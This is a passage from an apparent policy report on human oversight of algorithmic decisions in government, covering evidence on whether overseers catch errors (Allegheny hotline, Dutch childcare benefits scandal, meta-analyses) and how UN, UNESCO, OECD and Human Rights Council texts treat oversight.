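In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors. The careful overseer corrects 200 of them but wrongly changes 190 correct outputs, which leaves 490 errors, only 10 fewer than with no oversight. If *f*, the share of correct outputs the overseer wrongly changes, rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the overseer introduces 380 errors, which leaves 680.

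Telling overseers to be stricter does not solve this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the search for bad outputs as a signal detection problem, like listening for a faint tone in noise. A listener who reports a tone at the slightest hint will catch more real tones but also raise more false alarms. Similarly, a more suspicious overseer raises both *d* and *f*, and in the table the result is worse than no oversight. To reduce errors reliably, overseers must get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, for instance through training or better information.

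If the system improves so that *e* is 2 per cent, checking by the same careful overseer raises the error rate to 3.2 per cent. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people whom commercial face recognition software had matched. The volunteers were less likely to catch false matches that had passed stricter security settings. The study deliberately used the most difficult pairs at each setting, so its results are something like a lower bound on performance, but they show that *d* can fall as *e* falls.

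A small improvement may not be worth its cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads financial documents, under which review is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than the review costs. The careful overseer prevents a net 10 errors in 10,000 reviews, or one in 1,000, so review is worthwhile only if the average error does more than 1,000 times as much damage as a review costs. The wrongful removal of a child easily does that much damage, but a misread invoice probably does not.

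The formula also supports part of Baum and Laux's case. Suppose a warning tool flags 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, 400 of them errors, and the careful overseer reviews only those. With the same skill, the overseer corrects 160 errors and spoils 12 correct outputs, leaving 352 errors, compared with 490 after reviewing all the cases. Fewer errors remain because the overseer leaves most of the correct outputs alone. However, nobody reviews the 100 errors that the tool failed to flag.

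*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models human review of AI-flagged payment errors in SNAP, the main food assistance programme in the United States. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors flagged, so 64 per cent of detectable errors get fixed. When reviewers had only AI flags to work from, cutting either rate to 60 per cent reduced the number of jurisdictions that reached the study's target to 17, and raising either to 100 per cent increased it to 21. Better flagging and better reviewing therefore had the same effect. Neither helped with types of error that the AI could not detect.

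The formula has two limitations when rights are at stake. It gives the same weight to wrongly refusing a family food as to wrongly giving it. It also covers only corrections to individual cases. An official who noticed ten false car matches and had the whole program suspended would barely change *d*, but might save thousands of families from the same mistake.

### Blame without control

An overseer who cannot change outcomes may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

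The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but they were working from misleading information in the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Before the Air France crash, Airbus knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on that model of aircraft, but news reports likewise concentrated on the pilots.

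In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charging the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

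The Uber case is also the hardest one for Elish's argument, because the driver had a working brake and had reportedly been streaming a television show. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the driver had causal power and arguably lacked fitting intentions. But hours of uneventful watching also weaken self-control, and Uber had designed the job. Elish objects that the blame was out of proportion to the driver's control, which is compatible with the driver deserving some blame.

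Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and responsibility fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and the press covered the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. These are a few selected cases, seen mostly through American news coverage, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

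An overseer in name only can make a system look safe. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. The paper traces part of the problem to the word "loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, but keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed. "Human in the loop" can therefore suggest that a person controls a system when they only receive information about it. Companies also have a legal motive to use the phrase, because some protections in EU data law apply only to fully automated decisions.

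Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor for most decision systems. That seems unnecessary if people use it as precisely as Baum and Laux do, but Wilson and colleagues are right that readers should ask what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and what evidence shows that intervening makes a difference. For the Nevada referee who signs AI-drafted benefit rulings, the obvious evidence would be how often the referee changes a draft. A low figure could mean that the drafts are good or that the referee barely reads them. The agency could find out which by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many the referee corrects.

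## Do human overseers catch errors? The evidence

To count the errors an overseer catches, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong. Public agencies seldom know this about their own decisions, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers set the task and know the correct answers. Experiments are good at isolating causes, but they usually put people in made-up jobs with little at stake. Studies of working systems observe real officials making decisions about real families, but the researchers must partly guess what the right decision was.

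### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a human in the loop does. To compare very different tasks, the analysis used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

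People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Refusing a benefit or flagging a family is a decision task, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one for most public oversight.

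Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the kind of task. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the collection, the task changed while the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 per cent stayed the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent, below the AI's own 73 per cent. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent.

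According to the error formula for oversight, a person checking an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to avoid adding errors overall. People met this threshold when checking an AI's answers about birds, but not about hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

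The loss in these results is only relative to the AI alone. Compared with unaided people, the combination gained more when the AI was the stronger partner (*g* = 0.74). The results therefore don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. An agency that moves from unaided officials to officials with a good model can still expect fewer mistakes, though it shouldn't assume that the officials are correcting the model.

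The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The findings were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the two analyses' estimates of the loss are too imprecise to show that it has grown. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, so some entries may be wrong. Many of the experiments measured speed or creative quality, which have little to do with catching errors.

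Both analyses average the results of very different experiments, so neither can predict how well overseers in a particular welfare office will catch errors. Laboratory tasks probably overstate overseers' performance, because wrong answers are frequent enough to keep participants alert.

### Advice that discriminates

Accuracy is only part of what human rights law requires. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. The study, reported in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, began in February 2023 with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to simulate work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained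 models to predict who would do well, including a "generic" version that could use gender and nationality and a "fair" version that could not.

That summer, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's advice and a third saw the generic model's. Those who saw advice knew which kind of model it came from. Their screen also showed how each characteristic counted, so a participant might see a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female". All participants' pay depended on how well a person they had chosen performed.

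The professionals followed the generic model, which strongly favoured men, as readily as the fair one. When they decided without AI, they had favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the generic model, they discriminated against women instead. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Even when the model rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. The finding is more worrying than simple deference would have been, because a fairly weak influence from the model was enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination.

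Two features of the design limit the conclusions it supports. Participants had the same information as the models, so they could not contribute facts the models lacked. They were also rewarded for picking strong performers, and the generic model was the more accurate predictor in the researchers' checks (about 92 per cent against 85), so ignoring it on grounds of fairness could reduce their pay. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when an employer rewards performance and leaves fairness to individual conscience, but a poor test of overseers whose job is to prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described much the same situation at work. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

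Recruiters who can look beyond the AI's suggestions seem to do somewhat better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the gender fairness of the candidates that recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 after recruiters worked through the recommendations, and 0.813 when they skipped them and searched by hand. Oversight thus removed most of the gap between the AI and manual search. The fairest results came from recruiters who searched by hand after inspecting the AI's list.

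### Following advice that fits a stereotype

An overseer may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it.

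In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The researchers saw no evidence of automation bias in this result, but people may have trusted both sources too much. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the ethnic background of the teacher whose performance was being predicted. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no difference.

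Only the third experiment tested officials, and its 1,345 civil servants did not follow the advice more readily when it fitted the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made Dutch officials unusually alert to discrimination by algorithm. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since nobody had run the same test on them before the scandal. Officials may also differ from the public, or be more guarded when they answer a survey about ethnicity. So the evidence for selective adherence is reasonably good for ordinary citizens but weaker for the people who oversee government systems.

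### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal concerned childcare benefit, which covers part of working parents' childcare costs in the Netherlands. The Dutch state pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and adjusts the amount later, so honest mistakes are common. In 2013, amid public anger over benefit fraud, the tax administration began using a risk classification model to choose which applications staff should examine.

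Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each application for the risk that something was wrong, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. If officials had looked harder at foreign nationals in earlier years, they would have found more mistakes among them, and the model would have learned to send more foreign nationals' applications for checks.

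The official who received a file wasn't told why the model had scored it so high. The cause could have been an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality. An official who doesn't know the reason for a score can't check it, and can only search the file for something wrong. Parents were no better informed, and many received repeated demands for documents without learning what the supposed problem was.

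The tax administration suspended payments while it investigated. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could add up to tens of thousands of euros over several years. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Parents whom the administration accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Families went deep into debt, and some lost jobs, homes and marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,100 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2020. Its later comparison with similar families did not find that the affair had made such measures more likely.

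The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

The model was responsible for only part of this. Investigators also pursued whole childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to the families who used them. The case is also not clear evidence of automation bias, because even an official who looked carefully and found a small, innocent gap in the paperwork worked under rules that turned the gap into a ruinous debt. But the manual check was supposed to be the safeguard between a risk score and an accusation, and it gave these families very little protection.

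### Hotline staff who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call workers at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records with public services. If a family's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the case was labeled "mandatory" and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

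Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong data, such as zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, both before and after the launch. The accident provided unusually valuable evidence because researchers could not ethically plant such errors in a working hotline.

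Workers paid attention to the tool. Before it existed, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66 per cent of all the families that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled only because of the fault.

Workers overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels and 34 per cent of all labels, a real but modest difference. More than half of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. Not every override of a correct label was a mistake, since a risk score is only one reason to investigate and the county has limited staff. Even so, these figures alone do not show that the workers were very good at telling wrong labels from correct ones.

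Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those the fault had scored too low, and about 30 per cent of the rest. When a family should have had the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if it was correct. The results of the investigations supported the workers' decisions. In the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

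The comparison uses the recalculated score as its standard, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. Some details in the records also changed between the call and the recalculation. The study shows that trained staff can notice when a score doesn't fit the facts in front of them, but not how often they would notice that a model working as designed was unfair.

### What may account for the difference

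Unlike most of the other overseers, the Allegheny workers had their own view of the case. They had heard the caller, and they could open the original administrative records, which the fault had garbled on their way into the model. The Dutch official had a file and an unexplained suspicion. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the same few characteristics as the model. An overseer needs independent information to catch a false input, and can otherwise at best suspect an error because the output looks odd.

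The hotline staff had also done the job for years before the tool arrived, so they knew how to work without a score. This fits the finding that people improve on AI when they are better at the task than the AI is. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after 2016 would do as well, but their data can't answer this. If the skill came from working without the tool, it may be lost as experienced staff leave.

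The errors also differ in kind. A worker can see from a single file that a zero in place of a long family history contradicts the record, but a preference for men rarely shows in one file. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to a related difference in earlier research. Studies found automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Studies of forecasting, such as predicting who will do well on a course, more often found that people ignored good advice.

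Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, which the software's maker may measure by one statistic while a court applying discrimination law looks at the context. If people disagree about which shortlist was fair, nobody can show that an overseer who accepted the machine's list was biased towards the machine. The research is therefore strongest on factual mistakes, while much of the worry about rights concerns disputed judgments such as fairness.

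### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) asked whether laws that require oversight are backed by evidence that overseers catch errors. Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten texts related to risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, which is narrower than the usual sense.

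Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machines. Green objects that having a person rubber-stamp the decision is enough to avoid such a rule, and that most of the disputed government systems already have a person making the final decision. Some of these laws let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but only those who know about the right and can wait will benefit.

Another 14 documents rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green argues that officials use this discretion badly. Police officers monitoring live facial recognition in London judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight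 without defining it. They mostly call for people who can override the system, understand it and avoid over-relying on it, and Green argues that these abilities either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Two American state supreme courts, in Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016, allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County defended its own tool partly by pointing to its workers' discretion. If the human check doesn't work, such assurances remove the pressure to fix or abandon the algorithm. They also make the official using it what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

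There is less evidence for this second charge than for the first. In the court rulings, judges treated discretion as a reason to permit a tool, but nobody has measured how often an agency would have dropped a bad system if it could not promise human oversight. The examples on discretion are also mixed. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would release may be weighing public safety differently rather than failing to spot an error, although the racial disparities are much harder to excuse. Green acknowledges the Allegheny findings but contrasts them with research in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse.

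Green wants to keep human judgement in government decisions, but proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at the outset, regardless of who oversaw it.

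### What training, design and incentives can do

The usual reply is that these failures come from badly arranged oversight, and that better arrangements would help. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight never arises by accident, and that an organisation has to appoint people to it, train them and give them time. Hardly any participants in the experiments had been appointed in this way. The reply is reasonable, but so far few results support it.

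*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people from the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and attributed the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its students and participants were not randomly assigned to it, so the difference may have existed before any training. The study also found that automation bias and algorithm aversion need separate remedies, because reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. A course that only teaches officials to distrust AI could make them more likely to reject its output when it is correct.

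Explanations have received more attention than any other change to the interface. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor telling people how confident the AI was made a measurable difference to performance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw an explanation on every screen and still discriminated. In Allegheny, workers saw only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to look at the original records.

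Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than explaining the AI's output to people. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could have been chance. By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had enough studies to find that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared with both people alone and the better of the person or the AI alone. They stress that controlled experiments still have to test whether the division caused the improvement. In Telangana, software could search the vehicle records while an official visited the house, so that the official would add new information instead of a second opinion on the same data.

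Older research supports the use of incentives. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises studies in which people who expected to be held accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and relied less on the machine. In the research it summarises, a lighter mental load also reduced automation bias. What people are accountable for probably matters as much as whether they are accountable at all. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment had a stake in the outcome that encouraged them to focus on performance.

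The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends training, clear rules on when to override, and giving decision-makers data on their own record and possible biases. The experiment behind these recommendations tested none of them. Feedback is perhaps the most interesting, because participants complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right, and people seldom get better at a task without knowing this. Feedback is also difficult to provide in public administration, where a wrongly refused family may disappear from the records.

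So far the evidence on remedies does not refute Green, because no study described here shows that training, a new screen or a new incentive fixed oversight that had been failing. A particular agency with experienced staff and independent records might still be able to prove that its oversight works, which would satisfy Green's proposal. Under that proposal, the Dutch tax administration would have had to explain, before using the model to score families, how officials who could not see the reasons for a score were supposed to notice that it was wrong.

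## What the United Nations, UNESCO and the OECD have agreed

Since 2019 governments have endorsed human oversight of AI in several international texts. None of them requires, as Green proposes, that a tax office show in advance that its overseers can catch errors. All are soft law, and their drafters needed words that governments with very different legal systems could accept. The texts still differ in whom they address, which decisions they cover and how much they leave to each government, often because of a phrase of three or four words.

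### From "human determination" to "robust human oversight"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The principles are meant for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that take an active part in a system's life cycle, including those that deploy or operate it. These actors should have safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that fit the context and the state of the art. This is a very low standard. The officials in Telangana had this capacity when they handled Bismillah Bee's application, since they could depart from the software's finding if they gave reasons and evidence.

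When the OECD revised the principles in May 2024, it changed the phrase to "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that safeguards should also address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. It also added to a separate principle on safety that there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The addition matters because it covers stopping a whole system as well as correcting one output. The qualification "as appropriate" remains, however, and the operator judges what is appropriate.

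UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was more specific about which decisions need a person. Under its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death, or where its effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. This clearly covers removing a child from a family but not issuing a parking fine. Refusing a family a food card is arguable, because the state can pay back the money but the family has already gone short of food.

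In the Recommendation, UNESCO's member states also agreed that, "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Without the words "as a rule", this could prohibit AI in an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds without anyone's approval. The member states left room for such cases by accepting that people may cede control in limited contexts, provided that humans decide to cede it and stay responsible. A cardiologist who sets the device's thresholds would probably meet these conditions. Baum and Laux similarly count limits set in advance as a form of human control. The Recommendation also extends human oversight beyond the individual overseer to "inclusive public oversight", which is close to institutional oversight.

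The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which covers only non-military AI, in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states backed the text, and it passed without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through "review of automated decisions" or, where appropriate, "human decision-making alternatives" or effective redress for people whom such decisions harm. These examples, which correspond to human review, a right to opt out and a remedy, are the most concrete in any General Assembly text. Because the Assembly joined them with "or", a government that only paid compensation afterwards, without offering human review or an alternative to the automated decision, could say that it had followed the resolution.

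In a firmer paragraph, the Assembly calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that pose undue risks to human rights. Few systems meet the first description. Telangana, for example, could in principle run its software lawfully by sending an official to check every match at the applicant's home. The second description is wider, but the Assembly did not define "undue". The South Centre (2024) notes that the Assembly recognised discrimination and the reinforcing of structural inequalities as risks of AI systems without adequate safeguards, so a government could hardly argue that the resolution does not cover these harms.

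In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of common aims for digital technology, as an annex to a broader UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. They committed to "promote transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. "Commit" is stronger than "encourage", and "robust" is stronger than any adjective in resolution 78/265. But the Compact gives no examples of what oversight involves, so it is harder to tell whether a government has kept this commitment than whether it offers the reviews the Assembly suggested six months earlier.

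### A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

In the Compact, member states also promised two new institutions, which the General Assembly set up through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report that is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together once a year. Human oversight is one of its topics, but the resolution does not specify how to carry it out.

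The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel published a preliminary report that month. Neither can impose duties. The panel must avoid prescriptions, so it can assess how well overseers catch errors but can't tell a welfare agency to retrain them. The Dialogue is for exchanging views, and its chairs summarise the discussion instead of negotiating rules.

Their influence is therefore likely to come through other bodies that take up their work. This has already begun. The Human Rights Council referred to both the panel's preliminary report and the Dialogue when it adopted its own resolution on AI in October 2026. It would be particularly useful for the panel to assess the experiments and field studies on oversight, because negotiators have so far tried to strengthen the demand for "human oversight" mainly by changing the adjective in front of the term.

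### Human Rights Council resolution 63/15

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, dealt with AI in 2021 as one of several new technologies. Its resolution 47/23 reiterated the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" in applying them (UN Human Rights Council, 2021). In 2023, the states leading the negotiations decided to concentrate on AI, and Global Partners Digital (2023), a campaign group that followed the talks, saw a move "from diagnosis to a more substantive approach". The Council adopted another resolution on new technologies in July 2025, again without a vote.

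On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted resolution 63/15, on the implications of AI for human rights, without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany calls it the first detailed Council resolution devoted only to the human rights impacts of AI systems. Bangladesh led a core group that also included Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to a 2026 report by bdnews24, a Bangladeshi news site. Thirteen states from four of the UN's regional groups sponsored the text.

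The preamble of a UN resolution gives the background and reasons, and the numbered operative paragraphs contain what the body decides, requests or urges. In the preamble of resolution 63/15, the Council notes the need to promote "meaningful human oversight", together with transparency and explainability, accountability, accessibility, appropriate safeguards and access to effective remedies. It also maintains that human dignity and human agency should remain central to AI, from design to governance, and calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments to help states and businesses find and address harm.

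The Council begins the 23 operative paragraphs by reaffirming that AI can both help and harm human rights and that international law applies to its design, development, deployment, use and governance. It then calls on states to consider human rights when they write rules for AI, and to take appropriate measures against AI's negative effects. As Shany describes these paragraphs, governance measures should take account of different national contexts and capacities, let other states take part in regulation, and ensure access to information about AI systems.

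A Swiss news agency made a much stronger claim in a dispatch that La Télé published as *IA: le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), reporting that the resolution requires a human to control every decision involving AI. Read literally, that requirement would cover spam filters as well as asylum claims and go further than any other UN text on civilian AI.

The wording that Shany quotes does not support this reading. It sets a general aim of promoting "meaningful human oversight" but does not specify which decisions need a person, when that person should act or what they must be able to do. A universal rule would also fit badly with the Council's concern for different national capacities, since few administrations could afford to have someone control every automated decision. The dispatch therefore probably overstates the requirement. It may also exaggerate in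 reporting that any application that does not respect human rights must be banned, as this resembles the General Assembly's milder call in 2024 to refrain from or stop using certain systems.

La Télé reports that the Council will follow up with a discussion on AI in June 2027 and that the UN human rights office must deliver a report within a year. States could use the discussion and the report to settle what "meaningful" means.

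Shany welcomes the resolution but concludes that it "falls short in several ways". The Council names privacy, non-discrimination and access to information as rights that AI may harm, and these overlap with several of the seven rights in the bill of rights that Shany proposed in 2025. One gap compared with that bill is that the resolution's preamble promotes oversight but does not give a patient or a welfare claimant a right to a human decision. The claimant would still have to derive one from the older treaties, the difficulty that led Shany to propose new rights.

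In *HRC63* (2026), a joint statement on the session published by the International Service for Human Rights, civil society groups welcomed the attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted that the Council had not said enough about AI-enabled surveillance, freedom of assembly and association, or the greater risks for historically marginalised groups. Human oversight may not resolve the concern about surveillance. An officer who confirms each face match at a demonstration may prevent mistaken arrests, but people may still stay away because the police can correctly identify everyone there.

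### What the UN human rights office recommends

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) works for the Council but does not need its members to agree on every sentence, so its reports can be more exact than negotiated resolutions. Its June 2026 report on AI and human rights due diligence is the most detailed UN text on what states should do.

In the report, the office asks states themselves to carry out due diligence throughout a system's life. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, stresses that due diligence must also capture harm that is collective, group-based or cumulative. A single check before launch would miss much of this harm. The office recommends impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real use, with the participation of affected communities.

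The office recommends that people have a right to contest "AI-assisted" decisions after they are made, with access to human review and effective remedies. The word "assisted" closes the loophole that Green found in laws on fully automated decisions. Such a right would have covered Bee's application even though an official formally decided it.

Such a right still helps only people who know that software was involved. To address this, the office proposes a public register of the AI systems that the public sector uses, and published impact assessments. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the office also lists excessive trade-secret claims as an obstacle to justice. Telangana relied on such a claim when it refused to release its supplier's source code.

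The office says that a state that cannot effectively reduce a system's risks should refrain from deploying the system or prohibit that use. It names law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications as areas where precaution may require stronger limits. An agency therefore first has to decide whether the risks can be reduced far enough. Adding an overseer helps only if the overseer actually reduces them, which is often doubtful given the evidence from experiments and from the Dutch tax administration.

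If the agency making this judgement has already paid for the system, it has a reason to conclude that the risks are manageable. The office therefore also recommends independent oversight bodies and, for companies in higher-risk fields, supervisory authorities with powers to investigate, enforce the rules and require independent audits. Each country's own law and budget determine whether it has such bodies and whether they have enough staff.

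### Türk's red lines

Volker Türk, the High Commissioner who heads the office, went further when the Council opened its session on 7 September 2026. He called on governments to agree on red lines for AI and set up independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations vie* (2026). He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in the companies' supply chains, to agree on common limits. He also promised to write to the companies urging immediate steps to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful systems.

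A red line is a prohibition that holds whatever safeguards a system has. Global Partners Digital (2026) distinguishes harm that better design or oversight can reduce from harm inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. The distinction is sound, but most of the systems described so far cause the first kind of harm. Samagra Vedika's purpose, to find people who do not qualify for subsidised food, is lawful, and its harm came from bad matching and poor checks. A tool for identifying everyone who attends an opposition rally is a better candidate for a ban.

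Independent verification addresses a different problem, which is that companies mostly test their own systems. It would be a form of institutional oversight in which outsiders with access check a developer's evidence instead of relying on its assurances. It needs an agreed standard and an inspector with a right of entry, and no UN text has created either yet. Türk can bring governments and companies together for talks but has no power to inspect a laboratory.

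### Where governments, companies and campaigners disagree

Few governments openly oppose human oversight. They disagree more about which body should discuss AI, and about who gains from the rules.

The position of the United States has changed most. Its ambassador to the Council called the 2023 resolution a step forward, and it led the drafting of resolution 78/265 the following year. Under President Trump it has turned against UN involvement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. It objects more to the UN's role than to human oversight. In April 2025 the White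 House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of high-impact AI.

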